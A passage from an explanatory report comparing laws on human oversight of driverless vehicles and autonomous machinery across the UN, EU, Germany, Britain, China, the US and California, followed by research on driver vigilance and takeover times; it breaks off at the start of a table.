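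The UN rules separate automated driving features that need a fallback user from those that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, gives the UN's labels for these as ADSF-1 and ADSF-2, respectively. An ADSF-1 feature may prompt the fallback user to take over, but must first check that the user is ready. The draft GTR required continuous checks that the user was "awake" and "correctly seated". If the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's counterpart to the SAE's minimal risk condition. An ADSF-2 feature must operate without a fallback user, though there may still be people in the car. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) states that both kinds must aim to stop somewhere safe after leaving their operating conditions, so the requirement is no weaker when a human is aboard.

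Before a user can finish taking back control, the system must check whether they are "suitably engaged", partly from where they are looking. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC jointly proposed changes to this procedure in autumn 2026. They were concerned that the text could be read as requiring an ADSF-2 vehicle to begin a handover whenever someone asks for one, and wanted the vehicle to confirm first that the person was available to drive. Under their proposals, the system would also give up control gradually and could take it back if the person was not controlling the vehicle safely.

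This makes the occupant's power to overrule the car depend on how the software assesses them, which is almost the reverse of the immediate override that IMO's code provides for a ship's master. The sponsors have a good reason for it, since someone who has just woken up and grabs the wheel at motorway speed may be more dangerous than the software.

The same countries also asked for an explicit rule that an ADSF-1 vehicle must stop by itself if there is too little time for a safe handover. Without that rule, a manufacturer could design a system that hands the car to someone who is unprepared. This gap is serious because some drivers need many seconds to take over.

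### Remote assistance left for later

When a vehicle is empty, any human who intervenes during the journey will usually do so remotely, and the UN rules contain little about remote intervention. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the text submitted for adoption contained 19 references to things "remote" but defined only remote termination, the power to disable an automated driving feature from a distance until someone lifts the block. The working group that drafted the rules put remote assistance on its list of later work. Draft amendments are due by January 2029 under the group's next mandate, and its first meeting under that mandate was scheduled to open in The Hague on 7 December 2026.

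In October 2026 Britain proposed sorting remote support into four categories: termination, fleet management (watching vehicles without driving them), assistance and driving. It wanted the group to agree on definitions first, without adding requirements, and only then consider what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. For about the next two years, a manufacturer could therefore satisfy the international rules without any common standard for the people who provide remote support to its vehicles.

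### Why the AI Act's oversight article does not bind cars

The closest thing to a general human-in-command rule in binding European law is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Parliament and Council adopted in 2024. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many safety components of regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to

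- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles go further than the Expert Group's "in command", which did not require anyone to equip the overseer.

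Driving software looks like an obvious candidate for these duties, yet they do not apply to it directly. The AI Act lists existing EU product laws in its Annex I, which has two parts. AI in products under Section A, such as toys and lifts, has to meet the Act's own requirements. Section B covers products with their own approval systems, including aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and road vehicles. For high-risk AI in these products, Article 2(2) of the Act switches off nearly everything, Article 14 included. (A 2026 amendment changed the treatment of machinery, but road vehicles were in Section B from the start.)

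Articles 107 and 109 of the EU's AI Act amend the two main laws on vehicle approval. When the European Commission writes detailed rules under those laws about AI that serves as a safety component, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". The Act does not define how much weight they must be given. The Commission could copy Article 14's list of human overseers' powers into vehicle law, or decide that the overseers of a well-tested automated taxi need only some of them. Until it acts, nobody can challenge a carmaker for breaching Article 14.

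Supporters of the arrangement can point out that a vehicle already needs approval before sale, and that two overlapping sets of tests would cost a lot and might conflict. They can also argue that a rule written for software that screens loan applications fits badly with software that brakes within a fraction of a second. The drawback is that the most general statement of human oversight in EU law applies only indirectly to one of the most dangerous machines that most people use.

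Vehicles get their binding requirements from type approval instead. Regulation 2022/1426, which the Commission adopted in August 2022, sets out the tests for fully automated vehicles. It allows a "remote intervention operator" to help from outside the vehicle but not to drive it, because the automated driving system must keep performing the driving task. Passengers must have a way to ask the vehicle to stop. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to take UN Regulation No. 185 into its approval system soon after adoption. The UN regulation does not address remote assistance, so only the EU's own rules would cover it.

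### Germany: a supervisor who can say yes or stop

German law comes closest to putting a human in command of a driverless vehicle. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allows vehicles to operate without a driver in areas the authorities have approved, as long as a natural person acts as "technical supervisor". The supervisor is usually outside the vehicle and is not legally the driver.

This person's two main legal powers are to deactivate the vehicle at any time and to approve manoeuvres. A vehicle stuck behind double-parked cars, as in Calvert and colleagues' example, would stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. If the supervisor approved, the vehicle would carry out the manoeuvre.

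Even after the supervisor approves a manoeuvre, the vehicle must check it and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone. The vehicle then stays safely stopped. Under German law, the supervisor can therefore always halt the vehicle, but can make it move only if the manoeuvre passes this check. The supervisor need not watch the vehicle constantly, but must respond to its signals and contact the passengers if it has stopped because it cannot continue.

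Others take on the rest of the master's job. The keeper, meaning whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense, must maintain it and ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties. The keeper is also liable for damage regardless of fault, so a cyclist injured because a supervisor approved a bad manoeuvre can claim from the keeper without proving whose mistake it was. Compulsory insurance covers the claim. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle can perform the functions described above and that its radio link is secure enough.

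Germany has had separate rules for level 3 cars since 2017. The person who switches the system on is still the driver, even while the car steers itself. The driver may look away from the road but must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer handle the driving. The second duty is awkward because a driver who may lawfully look away must still notice those circumstances.

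### Great Britain: immunity for the person in the seat

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, starts from the question of when a person should stop being answerable for driving. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that is safe only while somebody watches it therefore fails the test. Whereas the EESC demands control "at all times", the British definition makes the absence of constant human supervision a condition of being self-driving.

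Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" once the self-driving feature is on. This user is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding or going through a red light, but keeps other duties, such as those concerning insurance and seat belts.

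The immunity ends after a "transition demand", the car's request that the user take over. The user has a set period to respond, after which the ordinary law applies again. A user who was asleep could then be held responsible for what the car does next. To limit this risk, the Act requires that the demand be noticeable and leave enough time to respond, and that the vehicle be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't.

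Vehicles that run with no user-in-charge need a licensed operator, a company that oversees the journey and must detect and respond to problems such as a breakdown. The licence goes to the organisation, so the Act identifies no individual equivalent to the technical supervisor in German law. But people inside the company, as well as the company itself, can face prosecution for withholding safety information from the regulator or giving false information. This offence is close to the tracing condition, because it targets somebody who knew what the vehicle could do and kept quiet.

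Ministers must issue a statement of safety principles that determines how safe these vehicles must be. Under the Act, the principles must at a minimum aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make roads safer. The government consulted on the principles in 2026 and planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. If there is an accident, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

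### China: safety officers and local rules

China wrote its national road traffic law for human drivers, and ministries and cities have added rules for automated vehicles through pilots, guidelines and local legislation. The transport ministry's guidelines of December 2023 require a driver or safety officer on board most automated taxis. A fully automated taxi may use a remote safety officer instead if the city government agrees and the taxi stays within a designated area. Each remote officer may oversee at most three vehicles.

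Local law decides much of the liability. Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, make the driver of an automated car liable for compensation. If a fully automated car has no driver, its owner or manager pays, and may recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. Privately used level 3 cars are at an earlier stage. In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved the first two models, for specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

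National technical rules are moving towards the UN text. *Automated Driving Systems* (UNECE, 2026) records a January 2026 UNECE meeting at which China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. If those provisions cover remote staff, Chinese law could be ahead of the UN on this issue, which the working group postponed.

### The United States: deploy first, answer to fifty states

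In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and the states regulate how people and companies use them. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal official has to approve a model before it goes on sale. A company can therefore decide by itself to deploy a vehicle unless a state requires a permit. NHTSA intervenes afterwards, through investigations and recalls.

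The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving systems. It voted for the GTR, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the country will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. Federal standards must be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. Reviewing safety cases before sale would also amount to an approval system, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues NHTSA has no legal authority to run. NHTSA is instead preparing voluntary guidance. Its proposed chapters include remote assistance and operational oversight, and comments are open until the end of July 2027.

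Federal rules have required human controls largely by accident, because standards for brakes, mirrors and displays assume a driver. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals cannot meet all of them. In 2026 NHTSA granted an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which builds such a vehicle. The usual exemption procedure limits a manufacturer to 2,500 vehicles a year, so it suits a pilot better than a mass market. NHTSA has been looking for a more general solution. Its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) asked for views on how 81 federal standards apply to unconventional designs, and the agency has since proposed to drop the steering wheel requirement for vehicles that only software will drive.

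Removing a vehicle's steering wheel affects who can command it. The officer who drove the Waymo car off Interstate 280 could do so only because the car had a steering wheel. A Zoox has no controls for a passenger or police officer to take over, so anyone who wants to influence its movement must go through the company.

States differ on who counts as the driver of an automated vehicle. California's vehicle code treats the person in the driver's seat as the operator or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the system to engage. Texas's 2017 law gave that role to the owner of the automated driving system. In Florida the system itself is the operator while it is engaged, so no human has that role. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, is meant to replace the state-by-state rules with a federal framework and expand NHTSA's authority.

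### Who may start, overrule and stop the vehicle

| Regime | Start | Overrule | Stop | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| UN rules of 2026, with a fallback user | User, within the operating conditions | User, once the system finds the user ready | User after taking over; otherwise the system | Manufacturer for the safety case; national law for crashes |
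| UN rules of 2026, no fallback user | Left to national law | No common rule on remote assistance | The system; remote termination where fitted | As above |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Left to national law | Remote intervention operator may help but not drive | The system; passengers may request it | Manufacturer for approval; national law for crashes |
| Germany, driverless | Keeper, in an approved area | Technical supervisor approves manoeuvres; the vehicle refuses dangerous ones | Technical supervisor, at any time | Keeper, without proof of fault; manufacturer for its own duties |
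| Great Britain, user-in-charge | User | User, by taking control | User, by taking control | Self-driving entity for the driving; user after an expired transition demand |
| Great Britain, no user-in-charge | Licensed operator | Depends on the operator's arrangements | Licensed operator must respond to problems | Self-driving entity for the driving; operator for oversight |
| China, driverless taxi | Operator, with the city's consent | Remote safety officer | Remote safety officer | In Shenzhen, owner or manager |
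| United States, driverless taxi | Company, with a permit where the state requires one | Company's remote staff; no federal standard | Company; regulators can suspend or recall the fleet | Varies by state |

Under most of these regimes someone can stop a driverless vehicle, but few give anyone a clear right to make it move. This reflects a reasonable assumption that a stationary vehicle is safer than one moving on doubtful orders. The assumption fails when the vehicle is blocking an ambulance or standing on a freeway in front of a fire. Germany has addressed part of the problem by letting the supervisor approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle would not have made on its own, though its software can still block the manoeuvre. In the United States, a company may give its remote staff similar powers or none, and the law on who must be able to move a stopped car varies by state.

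## What do the rules for self-driving machinery require of a human?

Driverless machines in mines, in warehouses and on farms work under different conditions from those on public roads. Unlike a city street, a mine pit can be fenced off, and the people near a driverless haul truck are mostly employees who know it is there and have had some training. One employer often controls both the machine and the people around it, and so can order everyone out of an area before the machine starts. That control also means that workers who distrust the machine can't simply keep away from it.

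The European Parliament's *Machinery* (2023), the text of a new machinery law that Parliament adopted that April, describes machines that do defined tasks in structured surroundings, some of which are expected to cope with unstructured ones too, such as construction sites. Even a vineyard, which has no through traffic, may have pickers in the next row.

### What a supervisor may do under EU law

That vote led to the EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230. It will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks across Europe. Vehicles that need EU type approval, including many tractors, have their own legislation, so a driverless tractor may come under different rules from a small weeding robot in the same field.

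The detailed requirements are in Annex III, and manufacturers must meet them before they sell a machine. The final text, published by the Council of the EU, defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. The "supervisor", the person responsible for supervising the machine, does not have to watch it all the time, because the text defines the "supervisory function" as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can give "limited orders".

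The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. It must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the moving machine and its working area, in person or through a device such as a camera, and the protective devices are working. The supervisor must receive a "complete and accurate view" of what the machine is doing and an alert when something dangerous requires intervention. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine "shall not be able to operate".

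Suppose a pallet falls in front of a driverless warehouse vehicle. The vehicle stops and alerts a supervisor in an office, who checks the camera image. She can leave the vehicle where it is, restart it once a colleague has cleared the aisle, or send it to a safe parking place. She cannot use the supervisory function to steer it on its normal round. If she restarts it while her colleague is kneeling by the pallet, the vehicle must still protect him, because its control system has to "perform the safety functions by itself" even when she has given an order. Germany's technical supervisor for driverless cars has a similar role, but can also approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes.

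The condition that the supervisor can see the machine is badly drafted. Read literally, it applies to stopping the machine as well as starting it, so a supervisor whose camera had failed could not stop it remotely. The legislators can hardly have intended that. The annex generally requires an emergency stop to be available at all times, but that section does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery. A sensible manufacturer would make the machine stop by itself if the camera picture is lost, and a separate requirement that a lost network connection must not cause a hazard also supports this design.

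The rules also leave uncertain which machines need a supervisor, because the requirement begins "where relevant". CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from the European farm-machinery industry, describes it as "the possibility to have a supervisor". Under the recitals in Parliament's text, the manufacturer determines which requirements apply to its product. The maker of a slow robot that works in a locked hall might reasonably conclude that the robot needs no supervisor, but an authority could later disagree.

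Annex III requires manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress by, among other things, "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This is a useful principle for designing a supervisor's job. Driver assistance on the road depends on this kind of monitoring, but a manufacturer who followed the principle would not make a supervisor's constant attention the main protection against an accident.

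### Keeping people and machines apart

The main protection has to come from the machine and its surroundings. Annex III gives two methods, and the risk assessment determines whether a machine needs one or both. The first is to run the machine in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, such as a light barrier that stops the machine when someone crosses it. The second is to equip the machine to detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle in its vicinity" that could create a risk.

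An enclosure protects a crouching worker even if the software mistakes them for a crate, provided that the barrier works and nobody has propped the gate open. But an enclosure is of little use for a robot that carries boxes for fruit pickers, because the robot has to be near them. Detection allows people and machines to share the space, but people's safety then depends on the sensors.

Training cannot replace either method. A manufacturer cannot, for example, tell employers to keep staff alert instead of preventing its robot from running people over. The regulation's general principles require manufacturers first to remove or minimise the danger through design, then to add protective measures, and only then to inform users about remaining risks and any training they need.

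### Machines that change their own behaviour

Some machines learn while they work, so after a year of use a machine may behave differently from the one the manufacturer tested. Annex III calls this "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The control system of such a machine must not cause it to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". A robot may learn a faster route between two shelves, for instance, but only within the space defined for it. The control system must also block changes to its settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the machine or an operator makes them.

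The annex requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe. This resembles the EESC's 2017 demand that people keep control of machines at all times, but the annex doesn't specify who makes the correction. It could be the supervisor, the employer's technician or the manufacturer through an update.

Where software ensures a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. The data is kept only to show a national authority that the machine complies, if the authority makes a reasoned request. The provision gives an injured worker no right to the data. An investigator could use it to see what the software decided, but, as with data from cars, that would not establish tracing. People on site may benefit more from another design principle, under which a self-evolving machine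 should, where relevant, tell operators comprehensibly "what it is going to do and why".

There was disagreement over who should check that machinery meets these requirements. In its *position paper on the EC proposal for a regulation on machinery products*, written while Parliament was still working on the law, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) supported compulsory assessment of high-risk machinery by an independent body instead of the manufacturer. It also wanted unions to have a say in how those bodies work. ETUC cited findings that some manufacturers had applied safety standards wrongly, through error or wrongdoing. Industry replied that outside certification would add undue costs, particularly for smaller firms. This is a serious objection because about 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to Parliament.

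The unions got part of what they wanted. Third-party assessment is compulsory for six high-risk categories, including software with self-evolving behaviour, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *New Machinery Regulation* (2023). ETUC had also wanted the law to treat all AI in machinery as high-risk, even AI with no safety function, because its decisions might create a danger later.

The EESC was more concerned with what happens after a machine arrives at work. In the key points of its 2021 opinion (EESC, *Machinery*), it called for special training for users, a clear way to attribute responsibility after accidents, and a role for workers' representatives in buying and installing new machines. That role would give workers some command over deployment, as Muller's "if, when and how" did. Annex III could not easily provide this because it regulates how manufacturers build machines, not how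 employers choose them.

### The AI Act hands machinery back

Machinery was originally in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so high-risk AI in a machine would have had to comply with Article 14 on human oversight as well as the Machinery Regulation. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) moved machinery to Section B, where road vehicles already were, with effect from 27 July 2026. Nearly all of the Act's requirements will now apply to machinery only indirectly.

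The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission writes and that Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements must ensure that the relevant parts of the AI Act "are reflected", including the section containing Article 14 and articles on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission must also ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act.

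This obligation is firmer than the one for cars. When the Commission writes vehicle rules, it only has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account", and it has no deadline. Machinery rules that left out human oversight altogether would be hard to defend in court.

The main argument for the move is that it avoids duplication. EUROGIP gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. Under the old arrangement, a manufacturer might have had to assess the AI component under one regulation and the complete machine under another. In principle, one assessment should now be enough. There is also a good engineering argument for a single set of rules. Annex III already specifies which orders a supervisor can give and what she must be able to see. Article 14 is more general, and its duty to guard against automation bias would be more useful to a designer if it were written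 for someone supervising forklifts.

The argument against this approach is that employers and workers have to rely on rules that do not exist yet. EUROGIP acknowledges that the real effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts. KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety and standards, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The legislators tried to avoid a gap by setting the same date for the new rules as for the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI in other products. If the Commission is late, though, Article 14 will not apply to machinery in the meantime. Until the new rules arrive, the existing requirements of Annex III will be the main protection, and manufacturers may use technical standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI complies.

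A less obvious gap concerns the employer. The list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent people and requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using such a system at work. The manufacturer may therefore have to provide a stop control, while the AI rules no longer require the employer to put a competent person in charge of it. General EU law on workplace safety still obliges employers to train and consult their staff, but it was not written for people who oversee learning machines.

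The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, although ETUC had asked for the opposite. The new definition excludes AI systems that their providers intend solely for convenience or for optimising performance. This could exclude software that sends warehouse vehicles along the quickest routes, even if those routes bring the vehicles closer to people.

### California's rule that someone must be at the controls

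California has the clearest legal requirement that a human be present. Section 3441(b) of its workplace safety rules requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls", as quoted by the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board. The Board writes the rules, and the agency Cal/OSHA enforces them. The rule requires the operator to be present, which an inspector can check from the edge of a field, but does not require attention or skill.

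The rule dates from the 1970s. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, it was aimed at rollovers and at the practice of jumping off moving machines, which had killed or injured field workers. Tractors of that period could not detect their surroundings, so letting them drive themselves was dangerous. Today the rule can instead endanger the operator by keeping someone in a seat where they could be hurt in a rollover or breathe in pesticide.

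Manufacturers have tried twice to change the rule. In 2019 the state denied a petition from the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM). The second petition came from Monarch Tractor, which makes a tractor that can run with or without a driver. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board recorded that in December 2021 Monarch asked for an exception, with safety conditions based on a trial that Cal/OSHA had allowed. Cal/OSHA recommended refusal, arguing that the rule clearly covered self-driving tractors even though it did not mention them. The Board rejected the petition by 4 votes to 3 on 16 June 2022, according to *Cal/OSHA Delivers Blow to Autonomous Tractors with Petition Denial*, a notice from a regional association of equipment dealers.

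Safety was only part of the Board's reason for blocking driverless tractors. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* reports that Board members recognised that the technology might make work safer, but several objected that the year-long trial had not involved farmworker unions or labour groups. The chair, David Thomas, said, "You have to have representative workers involved in this at some point." Better sensors would not have answered this objection, because it was about who should decide on deployment.

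In August 2024 Cal/OSHA issued a memo allowing driverless farm vehicles as long as no workers are in the zone of danger. In effect, California allows the first of the EU's two methods, separation, but not the second. A robot that relied on its sensors to avoid pickers could satisfy the Machinery Regulation but would be illegal in California without special permission. The memo is of little use for many crops. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau told Rice Farming that many types of farm work need people around.

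*Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) describes a case where the rule may be counterproductive. Autonomous machines can treat vine disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of sprays, but the code meant to protect workers requires a human to direct them.

An advisory committee of growers, manufacturers, unions, academics and regulators met three times to look for a better rule. It found almost no data on injuries from autonomous tractors, in California or abroad, largely because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary ones. Staff then set out four options in late 2025:

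- allow only light, slow, low-powered autonomous machines in fields with people
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, on the model of California's rules for autonomous cars
- have Cal/OSHA approve autonomous equipment before commercial use, with prompt reporting of accidents and near misses
- make no new rule for now, and rely on the case-by-case exemptions that already exist.

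Farm groups and technology companies disliked the first three. Similar machines already run without a rider in parks and along roadsides because the ban covers only agriculture, which Little called "an absurd situation." Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers expected hundreds of applications to overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Connie Bowen, who invests in farm technology, said young companies that raise money every 18 months would not survive waiting a year or more for a permit. Rob Carrion of the union Operating Engineers Local 3 wanted more information on accidents and near misses before the state decided.

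Carrion has the stronger argument on the current evidence, since nobody can show from injury figures that the machines are safe around people. But a ban on using them around people prevents anyone from collecting those figures in California. John Shutske, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was among the experts who proposed a solution: strict design standards, recorders that capture near misses, geofencing (virtual boundaries the machine must not cross), rules for notifying workers, and a performance review of each model that will operate near people.

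On 20 November 2025 the Board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and told the committee to find a faster solution, according to AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025). This account comes from a former petitioner that welcomed the result. AEM had warned that a process modelled on the one for cars could take close to a decade. Joe Alioto, the Board's chair at the time, described the staff report as purely informational and did not promise a decision soon.

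He kept that promise. In August 2026 the Farm Bureau pressed the state legislature to remove the barriers, but the AG Information Network of the West's *Farm Bureau Weighs In as California Legislative Session Ends* (2026) called the subject "unfinished business" when the session closed. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* scheduled the first stakeholder meeting in a new round for 1 December 2026, and the board had not yet identified which sections of the rules it might change. Nearly five years after Monarch's petition, the operator still has to be at the controls unless the field is empty or the state has granted an exemption.

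### Driverless haul trucks

Mining companies in Western Australia have relied on separation and remote supervision for much longer. Rio Tinto began testing driverless haul trucks in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region, in 2008, and supervises its fleet from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The trucks follow routes on a digital map of the mine, and the controllers in Perth don't steer them. The control system assigns each truck a stretch of road so that no two trucks use the same stretch at once.

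The trucks run in a designated autonomous zone with controlled entry. Every staffed vehicle that enters, such as a grader or a supervisor's pickup, carries equipment that reports its position to the control system. When people need to work on a road, a controller can lock that area on the map, and the trucks will not enter it until someone releases the lock. The mine can change the locked area during a shift, but the lock protects people only if the map matches the ground and they stay inside the area they asked for.

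A truck stops itself if it detects an obstacle or loses its connection. A controller can also stop it, and workers in the zone can carry a radio button that stops the trucks around them without anyone in Perth having to agree first. A pedestrian in front of a robotaxi has no such button. Restarting is more restricted, because someone has to establish why the trucks stopped and whether the road is clear.

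Driverless mine trucks have still had accidents. In August 2014, one collided with a water cart at BHP's Jimblebar mine. The cart's driver had not known that the truck was going to turn across the cart's path. In February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine hit a parked truck at low speed after a wireless network failure, and a month later two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar after heavy rain. A more attentive controller might not have prevented any of these accidents. Drivers at Jimblebar needed a better way to see where the trucks were about to go, and the trucks needed to drive more cautiously on wet roads.

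Rio Tinto reported in 2017 that no injuries had been attributed to its driverless trucks since 2008. That is encouraging, but it is one company's own count, and attributing an injury to a truck can involve judgement. The count is also not a rate, so it can't be compared with the injury rate for trucks that have drivers. Injury counts would miss both crashes of 2019, because nobody was in the trucks.

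## Does a supervising driver make an automated vehicle safer?

Supervising drivers do prevent crashes, but they are less dependable than the law assumes, and a better system may make them worse at supervising. Unlike the controllers in Perth who oversee haul trucks, the driver of a car with driver assistance has to catch a mistake the second it happens, sometimes after an hour in which nothing went wrong.

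Whether a supervising driver helps is a separate question from whether human drivers are safer than automated ones overall, and from whether it helps to have someone who can take a whole fleet off the road. A person can believe, without contradiction, that Waymo's software drives better than most people, that a bored owner is a poor safeguard, and that a regulator should be able to stop every Waymo in the state.

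### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. She argued that designers often automate because they think people are unreliable, but still leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tend to be rare and difficult, and the operator no longer gets the practice that routine work used to provide.

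Physical skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how a process behaves, because people learn it by controlling the process and seeing what happens. Someone who has been controlling the process also has an up-to-date picture of its state. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, whereas a driver who has to take over from an automated car gets a few seconds.

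She was equally doubtful that people could monitor an automated system. Research on attention had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Carmakers do roughly the opposite, selling driver assistance to people who may never have had a lesson in it. Bainbridge was writing about professionals, many of whom had more time to diagnose a fault than a driver has, so her argument probably applies more strongly to cars. However, it predicts only the direction of the effect, and experiments are needed to measure its size.

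### Attention over a long drive

Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth tested how well people kept up a radar operator's job. According to *Underload on the Road* (2021), performance falls mostly in the first 15 minutes, then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the thing to be spotted is rare, as when supervising a car on a quiet motorway. If this pattern carries over to driving, a rest stop every two hours comes far too late to prevent the decline.

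In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee and colleagues put drivers in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Their only task was to watch the road for hazards. The share of hazards they detected dropped steeply as the drive went on, and their reactions slowed. They also found the task demanding and stressful.

In 2022, Greenlee's team added a comparison with manual driving, because anyone might lose interest in a simulator after 40 minutes. Participants pressed a button when they saw a vehicle stopped unsafely in the lane and ignored vehicles that had stopped safely. Manual drivers did as well at the end as at the start, but those supervising partial automation raised more false alarms over time and became worse at telling the dangerous vehicles from the harmless ones.

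Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on real roads in four production cars, one of them a Tesla, for *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*. Drivers' responses slowed over time, and slowed more when the automation was on. A detection task is only a stand-in for driving, since someone who responds slowly to a signal might still brake in time for a lorry.

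Drivers also seem to judge their own alertness poorly. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports on experiments by Ben Morrison and George Nasser at Macquarie University. People using automated driving overestimated how aware and ready they were, yet recognised hazards more slowly than people who were actively driving. A driver who wrongly feels alert sees no reason to put the phone away or switch the system off.

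### How long a takeover takes

In a typical takeover experiment, the automation drives until it sounds an alarm, and researchers time how long the person takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, which averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers did not need to respond quickly.

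Holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. A visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a film on a fixed screen, added 0.29 seconds, so having to put something down seems to delay the first movement more than looking away does. People were one second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment, which fits Bainbridge's point about practice. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to an alarm they could hear or feel than to a purely visual one. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

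Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The participants also usually had one assigned task, whereas a real driver might switch between tasks such as messaging and eating. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied both the tasks and how often people switched between them, with 32 participants in a high-fidelity simulator. Both significantly affected how people took over, so results from single-task experiments may not apply to ordinary journeys.

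The average takeover time also obscures the slowest drivers, who matter most. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that a minority of drivers need much longer than the mean. Experimenters commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds' notice, but researchers recommend 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the situation. Longer notice isn't always better, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

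One set of manufacturers' records in that review covers 1,143 takeovers in real cars, which took an average of only 1.14 seconds. Such records come from test drivers, whose job was to watch the road, so ordinary owners may well do worse.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stopped lorry. It covers 30 metres for every second before the driver takes over. If she then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 30² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 64 metres, to stop.

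| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance to a standstill |
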